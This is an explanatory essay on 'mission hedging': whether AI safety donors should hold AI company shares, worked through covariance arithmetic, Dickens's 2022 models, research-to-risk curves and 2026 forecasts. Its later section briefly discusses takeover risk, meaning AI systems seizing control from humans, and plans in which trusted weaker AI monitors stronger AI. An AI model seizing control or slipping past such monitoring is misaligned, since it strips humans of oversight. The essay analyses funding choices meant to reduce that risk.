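# Is AI safety funding worth more when AI progress is fast?

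## The decision and the arithmetic behind it

AI safety funding is the money that foundations, companies, governments and individual donors spend on reducing the risks of advanced AI. It pays for technical research into keeping AI systems under human control, for policy work and for public advocacy. Donors with large funds rarely spend all the money at once. They keep the rest invested until they grant it, so they are also making an investment decision, even if they just leave the money where it is.

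Suppose a foundation has $100M for AI safety and must decide how much of it to invest in AI companies. It could buy shares in the firms that develop the most capable systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI (lab equity), or a fund that spreads the money across the whole stock market. If AI advances quickly, AI shares will probably do very well, and a foundation that holds them will have more to give away. Whether that helps its mission depends on what a dollar of safety work can achieve when AI advances quickly, compared with when it advances slowly.

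A fast world is a possible future in which AI systems fully automate AI research within a few years. In a slow world, full automation takes a decade or more. The transition is the period in which AI systems take over AI research and then most other work. Two worlds are enough to show how the decision works, though a careful funder would eventually want to model the many futures between them.

### Where the idea came from

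The idea of matching an endowment to its mission in this way comes from the debate over fossil-fuel divestment. Campaigners had been pressing universities and foundations to sell their fossil-fuel shares. Some did, while others kept a "firewall" between investing and grant-making and sought the best financial return. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, a US Federal Reserve Board working paper, Roth Tran (2017) proposed a third option, buying more of the objectionable shares than an ordinary investor would. She called this "mission hedging" and kept the name in the journal version (Roth Tran, 2019).

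*Mission insurance* (2019), an American Economic Association article about her work, uses tobacco as its example. If a cigarette company gets advertising laws weakened, its shares go up, and an anti-smoking foundation that owns some of them has more to spend when there is more to fight. If the company goes bust, the foundation loses money it no longer needs.

That reasoning holds only if a dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. Roth Tran describes two ways this can happen. Each increase in the problem may do more damage than the one before, as when losing the last patch of a species' habitat does far more harm than losing the first. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem, as when an advertising campaign persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit, so more people quit when more people smoke.

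Donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar, extended the idea to AI. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) included the portfolios of funders who care about the long-run future in a list of open problems. One option he raised was investing in companies likely to do particularly well if transformative AI arrives sooner than expected. These funders together held tens of billions of dollars, and he estimated that an extra percentage point of annual return over ten years could easily be worth more than $1 billion.

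Tobacco is an easier case than AI, though. When there are more smokers, a campaign to help people quit almost automatically achieves more. Faster AI progress may make safety work more urgent, but it also leaves less time to do it. We can't tell from the tobacco analogy which effect is larger.

### Wealth times impact

Write *W* for the wealth the foundation has when it comes to spend, and *V* for its impact per dollar, meaning how much good one more dollar of safety spending does. (Some writers call *V* "leverage", which invites confusion with borrowing.) The good done is then *W* × *V*. The foundation knows neither number in advance, so it has to compare averages over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Writing E for such an average:

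E[*WV*] = E[*W*] E[*V*] + Cov(*W*, *V*)

The first term multiplies expected wealth by expected impact per dollar. Any investor wants higher expected wealth, and a small funder's choice of shares doesn't change the expected impact per dollar. The second term, the covariance, measures whether wealth and impact per dollar move together. In each possible future, each of them differs from its average by some amount, and the covariance is the average of the product of those two differences. It is positive when the funder tends to be richer in futures where a dollar does more good, and negative when the opposite holds.

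So a portfolio can do more good by producing more money on average, or by producing the same average amount but with more of the money arriving in scenarios where each dollar does more good.

Roth Tran derives the same split for a small shift from one asset to another. Her version is more general because it uses the value of the last dollar spent, which may fall as the foundation gets richer. The identity above gives the exact amount of good done only if each extra dollar achieves as much as the one before. That is a reasonable starting assumption for a funder that is small relative to its field.

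The numbers in this example are invented. The fast world and the slow world are equally likely. If the foundation invests heavily in AI shares, its $100M becomes $300M in the fast world and stays at $100M in the slow one. If it diversifies, it ends with $200M in both. Expected wealth is $200M under either strategy, so AI shares have no advantage in expected return.

The remaining factor is impact per dollar. This example assumes that a dollar does one unit of good in the world where it does less and three units in the other. The totals below are in millions of units.

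| A dollar does three times as much good in the... | Portfolio | Good done in the fast world | Good done in the slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast world | AI-heavy | 300 × 3 = 900 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 500 |
| fast world | Diversified | 200 × 3 = 600 | 200 × 1 = 200 | 400 |
| slow world | AI-heavy | 300 × 1 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 |
| slow world | Diversified | 200 × 1 = 200 | 200 × 3 = 600 | 400 |

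The totals differ only because of the covariance term in the identity. Average wealth is 200 and average impact per dollar is 2 in every row, so the first term is always 400. Diversified wealth is the same in both worlds, so its covariance with impact per dollar is zero. AI-heavy wealth is 100 above average in the fast world and 100 below in the slow one. If a dollar does more in the fast world, impact per dollar is 1 above average there and 1 below in the slow world, so the covariance is +100. If a dollar does more in the slow world, impact per dollar is below average when wealth is above it, and the covariance is −100.

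The same calculation works for multipliers other than three. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good in the slow world and *k* units in the fast world. The AI-heavy portfolio then beats the diversified one by 50 × (*k* − 1). This difference is positive if *k* is above 1, negative if *k* is below 1, and zero if a dollar does equal good in both worlds, so the decision depends only on its sign. Different payoffs would change the 50 but not the sign, as long as the two portfolios have the same expected wealth and the AI-heavy one pays more in the fast world.

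The value of *k* also determines how much money is worth giving up to tilt the portfolio toward AI. With *k* at 3, the foundation could lose a fifth of the AI-heavy portfolio in both worlds, to fees or a poor purchase price, and still match the diversified one. It would have $240M in one world and $80M in the other, for an average value of (3 × 240 + 80) / 2 = 400. With *k* at 1.2, the AI-heavy portfolio's advantage is only 10 units out of 230, so a loss of less than 5% would erase that advantage.

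### Hedging, leveraging and ordinary profit-seeking

Mission-correlated investing means holding assets that pay most in the worlds where each dollar has the most impact. It is called mission hedging when money does the most good in bad worlds, so the extra money narrows the spread between good and bad outcomes. When money does the most good in good worlds, it is called mission leveraging, and the extra money widens that spread. "Leveraging" here does not imply borrowing.

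The gain of 100 in the example came from a correlation between wealth and impact per dollar, and the calculation didn't include how bad the fast world is. The danger of fast AI is therefore not enough reason for a worried funder to own AI shares, though people often assume it is. A fast world could be terrifying and still offer donors little worth funding, in which case the mission would be a reason to hold *fewer* AI shares than the market does.

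The calculation assumes that buying a small number of existing shares does not change the pace of AI. This fits Roth Tran's judgement that foundations averaging about $116M in assets are individually unlikely to have much effect on multi-billion-dollar firms.

Another common reason for buying AI shares is the belief that they are underpriced. Someone who expects faster progress than other investors do will expect the shares to rise as the others come to agree. That may be right, but it is a claim about expected wealth, and it would appeal equally to an investor with no interest in AI safety.

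The two reasons can point in opposite directions. With the payoffs from the example, a foundation that gives the fast world a 70% chance would expect to have $240M with the AI-heavy portfolio and $200M with the diversified one. But if a dollar does three times as much good in the slow world, the AI-heavy portfolio yields 300 units of good on average and the diversified one yields 320, where one unit is the good that $1M does in the fast world. Choosing the AI-heavy portfolio would then make the foundation richer on average, but it would do less good.

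### How far apart the forecasts are

The covariance also depends on *p*, the probability of a fast world. With two worlds, it equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap in wealth between them times the gap in impact per dollar. At even odds in the example, this is ¼ × 200 × 2, or 100. The covariance shrinks toward zero as *p* approaches zero or one, because a funder who is certain about the pace of AI has no uncertainty left to invest around. The forecasts published in 2026 suggest that nobody has good grounds for such certainty.

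The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the fast end of the range of forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said on 10 November that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

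The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and experienced forecasters is at the other end of the range. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May and gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

A survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016, falls between them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that its 1,580 respondents saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. The answers also date from December 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

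Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Automating AI research is narrower than automating all work, and could come years earlier. But different definitions can't explain most of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a top-10% expert on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. That looks harder, if anything, although it has no explicit cost limit, and the group still thinks it may be little more than a year away.

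Timing explains a bit more, since the other two surveys closed long before the evidence behind the November forecast appeared. That forecast relied heavily on a new report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

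Forecasts that move so much on one report deserve some caution. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The November jump came in a rushed post, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

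The fast forecasts may also rest on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the systems reliably complete much shorter tasks in messy real work than the forecasts imply. He argues that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, but it applies less to METR's estimate for Anthropic because Naam uses little if any Anthropic data.

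The recent track record favours the faster forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. This is a reason to discount a date like 2050, but it gives little reason to be sure of 2027, because we can't infer from those errors how hard the remaining steps are.

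If one funder put the chance of a fast world at 80% and another put it at 20%, they would disagree about whether AI shares are a good buy. But with the payoffs in the example, both would calculate a covariance of 64 if a dollar does three times as much good in the fast world, and −64 if it does three times as much in the slow one. On this part of the decision, their forecasts matter less than their views on which world a dollar does more good in.

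## Choosing a model of how safety spending reduces risk

To judge where a dollar does more good, a funder needs a model of how safety research reduces risk. The simplest model is a curve, with the total amount of safety research completed before the transition on the horizontal axis and the probability that the transition goes well on the vertical axis. One more dollar moves the field slightly to the right, so its impact depends on how steep the curve is at that point.

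Fast progress leaves less time for safety research, so the field ends up further left on the curve relating research to risk. If the curve is steeper there, a dollar does more good in a fast world and the foundation should tilt towards AI shares; if it is flatter, the foundation should tilt away from them. Nobody has measured the curve, so people who agree about almost everything else can favour opposite portfolios because they assume different shapes for it.

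### Two curves with opposite answers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field completes 1 unit of research before the transition in a fast world, 5 units in a middle world and 20 units in a slow one. One funder thinks that *x* units of research give a success probability of *x*/(*x* + 10). This is a diminishing-returns curve, because each unit adds less than the one before. Another funder prefers an S-shaped curve, *x*²/(*x*² + 100), which starts almost flat, gets steeper until about 6 units and then levels off. Both curves start at zero, reach 50% at 10 units and approach 100% as research accumulates.

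The table gives the slope of each curve, in probability gained per extra unit of research.

| Curve | Fast world (1 unit) | Middle world (5 units) | Slow world (20 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 0.083 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| S-shaped | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| S-shaped, and the fast world needs twice the research | 0.005 | 0.064 | 0.016 |

The slope is the right measure for a funder who adds much less than a whole unit. In the fast world, paying for a hundredth of a unit raises the chance of success by about 0.08 percentage points on the diminishing-returns curve and 0.02 on the S-shaped one.

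The last row covers the case where fast progress also makes the problem harder, for instance because new kinds of AI system appear before researchers understand the old ones. If the fast world needs 20 units for even odds and the other worlds need 10, the 100 in the fast world's formula becomes 400.

In the two-world example, the result depended on *k*, the good a dollar does in the fast world divided by the good it does in the slow one. Here *k* is 7.4 with diminishing returns, so the AI-heavy portfolio wins easily. With the S-shaped curve, *k* is 1.2 and the portfolio wins narrowly. If the fast world is also harder, *k* is 0.3 and the portfolio loses.

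Adding the middle world shrinks the differences. Suppose the three worlds are equally likely, AI-heavy wealth is $300M in the fast world, $200M in the middle one and $100M in the slow one, and diversified wealth is always $200M. The AI-heavy portfolio then does 26% more good with diminishing returns, 2% more with the S-shaped curve and 6% less if the fast world is harder. With the S-shaped curve, a dollar does the most good in the middle world, where AI shares pay only an average amount. A funder who believes in that curve would want an asset that pays best when progress is moderately fast, which ordinary shares don't do.

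Each curve can also be read as a funder's belief about how hard the problem is. Both funders think 10 units of research have an even chance of being enough, but the funder with the diminishing-returns curve gives a single unit a 9% chance, while the funder with the S-shaped curve gives it 1%. Much of the case for funding safety work for worlds where AI progress is fast therefore depends on a decent chance that the problem is easy.

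One reason to expect an S shape is that success may require several things at once. Suppose it takes two independent breakthroughs, perhaps a way to train AI systems to be honest and a way to check that the training worked. The chance of each follows the diminishing-returns curve, and each unit of research advances both. The chance of getting both is the product of the two chances. An extra unit of research then raises that chance by 0.015 in the fast world, 0.030 in the middle one and 0.015 in the slow one. If three breakthroughs are necessary, the increase falls to 0.002 in the fast world and stays at 0.015 in the slow one. So a funder who thinks one good idea could be enough should shift funding towards AI, and a funder who thinks it takes three should shift funding away, even if they agree on how hard each idea is to find.

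### Logarithmic returns

People in effective altruism often start by assuming that research has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the total adds the same value. Going from $1M to $2M then does as much good as going from $100M to $200M, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total. With 1 unit of research in the fast world and 20 in the slow one, *k* would be 20.

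Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has written on how to prioritise research, proposed this as a rule of thumb. The argument for it is that we often can't say how hard a research problem is, even to within a factor of ten, until someone has solved it. If a problem is as likely to take between 1 and 10 units of effort as between 10 and 100, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of solving it.

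The rule can't hold everywhere, because a probability can't exceed 100%. But the diminishing-returns curve stays close to the rule in the middle of the curve's range. Doubling from 5 units to 10 raises the chance of success from 33% to 50%, and doubling again to 20 raises it to 67%.

The rule applies to all research on a problem, including work already finished. If the field had completed 10 units before today, the totals at the transition would be 11 in the fast world and 30 in the slow one, and *k* would fall from 20 to 2.7. That still favours AI shares, though much less. It is hard to judge how much of the existing research would still be useful for a transition two years from now, and *k* depends heavily on this.

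None of this depends on whether the world spends enough on safety. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses a framework by the economist Chad Jones to argue that the world should spend a lot more. If that is true in every scenario, it is a reason to give more, but it is little help in choosing which shares to hold in the meantime.

### The urn of ideas

In 2022 Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors in effective altruism, tried to calculate whether AI safety donors should mission hedge. In his main model, the value of a dollar is proportional to the speed of AI progress, which he defines here as one divided by the number of years until transformative AI. A dollar therefore does twice as much good in the model if transformative AI arrives in five years instead of ten.

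He supports this by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might turn out to be the crucial one, and researchers draw the most promising first. They make few draws when time is short, so the last idea they reach is still fairly good. With more time, they get down to the unpromising ideas, and one more draw adds little.

A long wait also gives other people more chances to draw the same idea. A donor who pays for a crucial discovery 20 years before the transition has probably only made it happen sooner. Slower progress adds to this effect by giving institutions more warning and more help from AI labour, as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out. The urn model gives a straight-line relationship only if the chance that nobody else would find the idea falls in proportion to the time available. Dickens noted that this is only an approximation, and that a more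 accurate urn model would make hedging look worse.

The urn model suits a problem that one insight could solve. It fits less well if ideas build on each other, because early draws are worth little until later ones complete them. It also treats a draw as equally quick in every world, but a four-year research project is no use in a world with two years left.

### Success only above a threshold

Dickens also considered an all-or-nothing model, in which transformative AI arrives once AI progress reaches some unknown level. If the field has done enough alignment research by then (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the future goes well and has a value of 1. Otherwise, its value is 0.

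In this model, a donation makes a difference only if the field would otherwise fall just short of enough research. The money is wasted if enough research would have happened anyway, or if the field was never going to get close. Dickens saw that this could be a reason for mission leveraging, since faster progress makes the field less likely to finish in time and so may lower the value of one more piece of research.

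He set the model aside because its results depend heavily on the forecasts that go into it, and because people tend to believe that research is worth more when less of it is happening. The first is a fair complaint about the model's usefulness, but it doesn't make the model wrong. The second is weak evidence against the model. People may believe it because it is true of most research fields, where nobody faces a deadline.

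*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a 2026 reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, applies similar reasoning to money that donors save for later. It argues that by the time they spend it, humanity will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of funding available. These outcomes are the two flat ends of the S-shaped curve, so the argument works only if the world is unlikely to be on the steep part between them when donors spend the money.

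A pause in AI development would give a fast world time for more safety research, which would move it along the curve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) modelled the best time to launch superintelligence for people alive now. Under many settings of his model, the best plan was to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Suppose such a pause let the field complete 5 units of research in the fast world instead of 1. On the S-shaped curve, a dollar there would do three times as much good as it would without the pause, and on the diminishing-returns curve it would do about half as much. So whether a likely pause is a reason to hold more AI shares or fewer also depends on the curve.

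### Money that compounds until AGI

In a third model, which Dickens called "compound until AGI", every dollar has some chance of solving the problem, with diminishing returns, and the donor's wealth grows until transformative AI arrives. A long wait therefore gives the donor's money more time to grow, whereas in the urn model it makes a dollar less valuable.

One extra percentage point of annual return makes a fund 3% bigger after three years in a fast world and 16% bigger after fifteen years in a slow one. If safety spending has logarithmic returns, a given percentage increase in the fund does the same good whatever the fund's size, so the extra point is worth about five times as much in the slow world. Giving up some average return to be richer in fast worlds therefore does the most harm in slow worlds, where that return would have compounded for longer.

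Dickens could not find any plausible inputs for which moving a dollar into the hedge was better in this model. It was better only with absurd inputs, such as a hedge whose annual returns had a standard deviation of 300%. He thought this model might be more accurate than the linear one, but he used the linear one for his main results because this one gave the same answer for all plausible inputs.

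The weak point is that the donor spends everything at the end, which assumes the field could turn a large sum into research immediately. A realistic donor would spend some money every year. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* models yearly spending but leaves out investment returns, so it can't show which assets to hold.

### What Dickens found in 2022

Many large donors have most of their wealth in the shares of one company. Dickens asked whether they should replace those shares with a basket of AI-related shares or with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. To compare the two fairly, he scaled both to a volatility (the standard deviation of annual returns) of 30%.

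Dickens expected a global mix of shares and bonds to return 5% a year with a volatility of 9%. To raise the volatility to 30%, an investor has to borrow enough to hold about $3.30 of assets for every dollar of wealth, which at 2% interest gives an expected return of 12%. He expected the AI basket to return 7% with a volatility of 25%, or about 8% when scaled up to the same volatility. With borrowing, the diversified portfolio's expected return is therefore about four percentage points a year higher, though the AI basket's smaller overlap with what the donor already owns offsets part of that gap.

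He also tried a "factor portfolio", which mostly holds shares that are cheap or have recently been rising. He thought this could return 19% at the same volatility, and the AI basket didn't match it under any assumptions he considered plausible.

The hedge beats the global portfolio only if a dollar is worth noticeably more when AI shares have done well. In the linear model, that depends on how much AI progress varies from year to year and how closely the shares follow it, and Dickens had no direct measure of either.

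He used three stand-ins for the variation in AI progress. The revenue of US industries from 1973 to 2013 had a volatility of 18–20%. Scores on AI benchmarks from 1985 to 2019 gave 15%. Forecasts of AGI on the prediction site Metaculus gave 9% when he compared forecasters with each other and 4% when he followed the group's forecast over time. From revenue to benchmarks to forecasts, the measures become more relevant to AGI but have less data behind them.

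The correlations were low. An industry's share prices correlated at 0.21 with its revenue. Semiconductor shares correlated at 0.17 with benchmark progress between 2008 and 2021, barely higher than the 0.15 he found for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He guessed that a carefully chosen basket might reach 0.4, and treated 0.5 as the upper limit.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation the hedge needs to beat the global portfolio |
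|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible value |

In each of the first three rows, the volatility times the correlation is about 5%, which means that at the break-even point a dollar is expected to be worth about 5% more than average after a typical good year for AI shares. In the invented examples above, the value of a dollar varied by a factor of three or seven. Dickens's result was unfavourable to hedging partly because his inputs describe ordinary yearly changes, while a funder who thinks in terms of fast and slow worlds is worried about much larger ones.

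He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with the next dollar they move. He was only 60% confident that they should not hold more AI shares than the market does, because they might have other reasons to own them.

The ideal portfolio can still contain a hedge, despite his result for the next dollar. When he allowed unlimited borrowing at no cost, the best portfolio under the linear model had 5–24% of wealth in the hedge, alongside diversified holdings worth roughly three to five times the donor's wealth. When he capped total holdings at twice the donor's wealth, the hedge disappeared. Hedging had some value in his model, but borrowing to buy more of the diversified portfolio had more.

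Dickens's write-up is inconsistent about risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra money loses value as the donor gets richer. He lists it as 1.5 in one place and 2 in another, where he says he chose it to be generous to hedging. At 1, doubling a donor's wealth halves the value of the next dollar, and at 2 it cuts it to a quarter. The results probably used 2, because a rough recalculation with that value and his other inputs comes close to the break-even correlations above. With 1.5, the hedge would need a correlation of about 0.33 at 20% volatility, so a less generous value would have made hedging look worse.

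Dickens acknowledged that he had more or less made up the functions linking AI progress to the value of money, and that different functions could reverse the advice. Four years later, in October 2026, he published a post on giving now versus later for AI safety in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore. He began by saying that he had spent eight years trying to come up with a good model.

### The replies

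One reader asked why the diversified portfolio used borrowing and the AI basket didn't. Dickens answered that he had borrowed for both, though he might have forgotten to say so. The reader then suggested that the AI basket deserved more borrowing, since it is only valuable in worlds where AI takes off. This has some merit, because a donor can afford to lose money on a hedge in the worlds where it isn't needed. But borrowing also makes it more likely that a temporary crash wipes out the position before AI takes off, leaving the donor with no hedge.

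Another reader pointed out that Dickens's result doesn't settle whether AI shares are underpriced. Judging by his numbers, underpricing seems like it could easily matter more than hedging. With a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, which is an unfavourable case for hedging, the AI basket had to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to overtake the global portfolio, and by ten to overtake the factor portfolio.

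The same reader warned that a donor who is right about AI may still be wrong about when other investors will notice. They might notice well before AI visibly affects economic growth. That would benefit a donor who already owned the shares, but anyone who bought afterwards would have missed the lower price.

Dickens himself raised perhaps the best objection, which is that his result depends on cheap borrowing and some investors can't or won't borrow. He thought donors with strict limits on borrowing should probably hedge on the margin. But part of hedging's advantage for them has little to do with AI. In the case without borrowing, he compared an all-share basket with a global portfolio that includes many bonds, and he expected the shares to earn more anyway.

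### Inputs that events have overtaken

The Metaculus forecasts date from April 2022, when the median implied about 22 years until AGI. Several forecasts from 2026 are far shorter and change more. Dickens measured progress as one divided by the years remaining. By that measure, Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision of his date for fully automated coding raised progress from about 28% to about 45%, so a volatility of 4% now looks much too low. The comparison is loose because this is one person's forecast of a narrower milestone, and because the measure swings more widely as any date gets closer.

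Higher volatility should lower the correlation the hedge needs. If the 5% rule held, a volatility of 50% would require a correlation of only 0.1. But when Dickens tested a volatility of 51%, a figure he got from the growth in the size of AI models, he reported that the hedge needed a correlation of 0.4. He didn't explain why this was higher than the 0.25 he found at 20% volatility, so it is hard to say what result his model would give with today's numbers.

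Dickens's correlations are also out of date. His data end in 2021, when the companies doing the best AI research were mostly giants like Google, whose share prices had little to do with AI. Few companies worked only on AI, and those that did were new. Anthropic has since gone public. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes a newspaper interview that calls this a "record-breaking IPO". Anthropic's shares should follow AI progress more closely than a semiconductor index did, though they haven't traded long enough to check. Dickens also assumed that almost no donors were already hedging AI. That is harder to believe now that some donors own Anthropic shares.

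The cost of borrowing may matter most. Dickens assumed 2%, and interest rates rose well above that within a year. Each extra percentage point of interest lowers the expected return of the diversified portfolio, which relies heavily on borrowing, by about 2.3 points, and that of the AI basket by only 0.2. At 4% interest, the portfolio's expected return would be 7.3% and the basket's 7.6%, so the basket would no longer start with the lower return. This overstates the change, because expected returns on bonds rise with interest rates. Still, a donor who cites the 2022 result today should at least redo this part of the calculation.

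Assuming a lower return on AI shares would move the result in the other direction. Dickens assumed that these shares would earn the same return as the stock market. But *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a market in which ordinary investors buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI displacing their consumption. These investors should be willing to accept a lower average return for that protection, and a foundation that buys the same shares would have to accept it too.

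How much return is worth giving up also depends on the curve. In the two-world example, a funder who believes in the diminishing-returns curve could lose up to 28% of the AI-heavy portfolio and still come out ahead, while one who believes in the S-shaped curve could lose less than 5%.

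## Comparing the opportunities under fast and slow progress

A curve linking research to risk shows how much one more unit of research is worth in a fast world and in a slow one. But the two worlds may also differ in takeover risk (the probability that AI systems seize control from humans), in how much research a dollar buys, and in how good the future is if humans keep control. These differences also affect *k*, the fast-to-slow ratio of impact per dollar.

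### The case for fast worlds

Most arguments that safety funding is worth more when AI progress is fast start from takeover risk. The most practical plans for preventing a takeover rely on weaker AI systems that people already trust. These systems would monitor stronger ones, help train them and contribute to alignment research. If capabilities jump, the trusted systems fall too far behind to do this, and people have less time to notice mistakes. This explanation comes from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Taylor and MacAskill agree that fast progress is probably riskier, but doubt that a donor's money always does more good in that case.

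A higher risk leaves more room to reduce it. If takeover risk were 40% in the fast world and 5% in the slow one, no amount of spending could cut it by more than five percentage points in the slow world. But a risk can also be high because nothing affordable reduces it. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* describes how the choice of which worlds to focus on depends on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely will expect most of the danger to be in unusually fast worlds, and should concentrate on those. Someone who thinks it is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if progress is slow, and should invest in the slow worlds. For this second person, fast worlds are on the flat early part of the S-shaped curve, where extra spending barely reduces the risk.

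Another reason to favour fast worlds is that safety work is more neglected in them. If the transition comes soon, governments and other donors will have had little time to respond, so each person already working on the problem makes up a larger share of the total effort. Work aimed at a nearby transition also involves less guessing, because we know roughly which companies would build the systems and how. A transition after a long slump in AI might involve different companies, methods and countries.

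One reason fast progress might be safer, according to Taylor and MacAskill, is that it would probably use today's training methods. Today's systems learn from human text before any later training, which may make it relatively easy to get them to act on human values. A later generation might instead learn from scratch by winning strategy games, which Forethought expects would make them much harder to steer. Taylor and MacAskill still think takeover risk is lower overall when progress is slow.

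### Cotton-Barratt's estimates

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to quantify the neglect argument. He compared scenarios in which roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035 with scenarios in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085. Almost everyone at the time thought the later scenarios were much more likely, and he asked whether work on the early ones could still be worth more.

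He assumed logarithmic returns to all the work that people will ever do on the problem. Comparing early scenarios with later ones then takes three ratios, which he multiplied together:

- how likely the early scenarios are, relative to the later ones
- how relevant today's work would be to each
- how much total work the later problem will receive, relative to the early one

In his second model, he instead assumed that work done today attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% now leaves it 1% higher for good. The comparison then depends on the ratio of past work on the two problems rather than on the total work up to the deadline.

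Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

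Using the medians, work on the early scenarios is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, times as much as work on the later ones under the first model. Under the second, it is worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much, which slightly favours the later ones. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to be between these two, and concluded only tentatively that early scenarios deserved more attention.

He had to account for how likely each scenario was because he was choosing what to work on before knowing which would occur. An investor leaves those probabilities out of *k*, which depends on the value of a dollar once the world has turned out fast or slow, because the portfolio calculation includes them separately. Without the probability ratio, the first model gives a *k* of 15 and the second gives 3. With the most pessimistic estimates, the first gives 0.7 and the second gives 1, but every other combination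 of estimates in the first model favours the early scenarios.

That argument is less decisive than it looks. Cotton-Barratt warned that it depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and neglect can matter little if returns follow an S-shaped curve. His early period also ran to 2035, so it includes futures that now count as moderately slow. He estimated the factor of 10 in total work for periods decades apart, and the difference in total work between a transition in 2027 and one in 2035 should be smaller.

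He also suspected that people avoided early scenarios for a bad reason, which was that anyone who prepares for a scenario with a 1% chance will probably look foolish afterwards. By 2026, attention had shifted enough toward short timelines that a reader of Forethought's note, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, suggested that people in the field were neglecting medium and long ones.

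### Which work is worth more early

How close the work is to the event also matters, but differently for researchers and investors. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared doing work early with doing it late. (Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) His main reason for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that a researcher who spends a decade on AI safety too early may pick the wrong part of the problem or do something mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

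Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. A change of direction helps more if it comes sooner, and so does training, because people have longer to use what they learn. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, though growth slows once the most interested people have joined. Some research also has to be done in sequence, although he was least sure how much of a head start this requires.

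When Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040, and the leading AI researchers among them gave the same chance by 2050. He therefore recommended growth and direction-setting for the next decade, and focusing more on specific research afterwards. If human-level AI is only a year or two away, the same reasoning favours specific research now, because researchers can already see what the problem looks like and new recruits won't have time to become useful.

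This is often given as a reason to think money does more good in a fast world, but it doesn't apply to money that is still invested. Suppose the transition comes in 2035. A grant made in 2026 would be nearsighted, but a foundation that waits until 2033 would be as close to the transition as one that makes grants in 2025 for a transition in 2027. Nearsightedness comes from spending early, so a patient investor can avoid it in either world. Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio of 1.5 therefore mostly doesn't apply to a foundation that holds its money until the transition is near, and the *k* in his first model falls from 15 to about 10.

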